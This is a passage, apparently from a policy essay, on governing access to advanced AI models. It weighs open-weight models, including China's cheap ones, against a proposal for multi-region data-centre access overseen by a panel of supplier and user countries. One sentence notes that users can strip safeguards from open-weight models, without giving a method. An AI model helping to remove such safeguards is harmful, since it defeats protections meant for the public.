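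Models with published weights avoid this danger because nobody can take them back, which makes China's cheap open models attractive. But users can remove the safeguards from such models. For the most capable models, governments could instead promise access through data centres in several regions and let a panel of supplier and user countries decide whether a safety concern justifies cutting anyone off. The United States would have to give up some of the control it used in June, but in return poorer states would have a reason to accept limits on what they may build.
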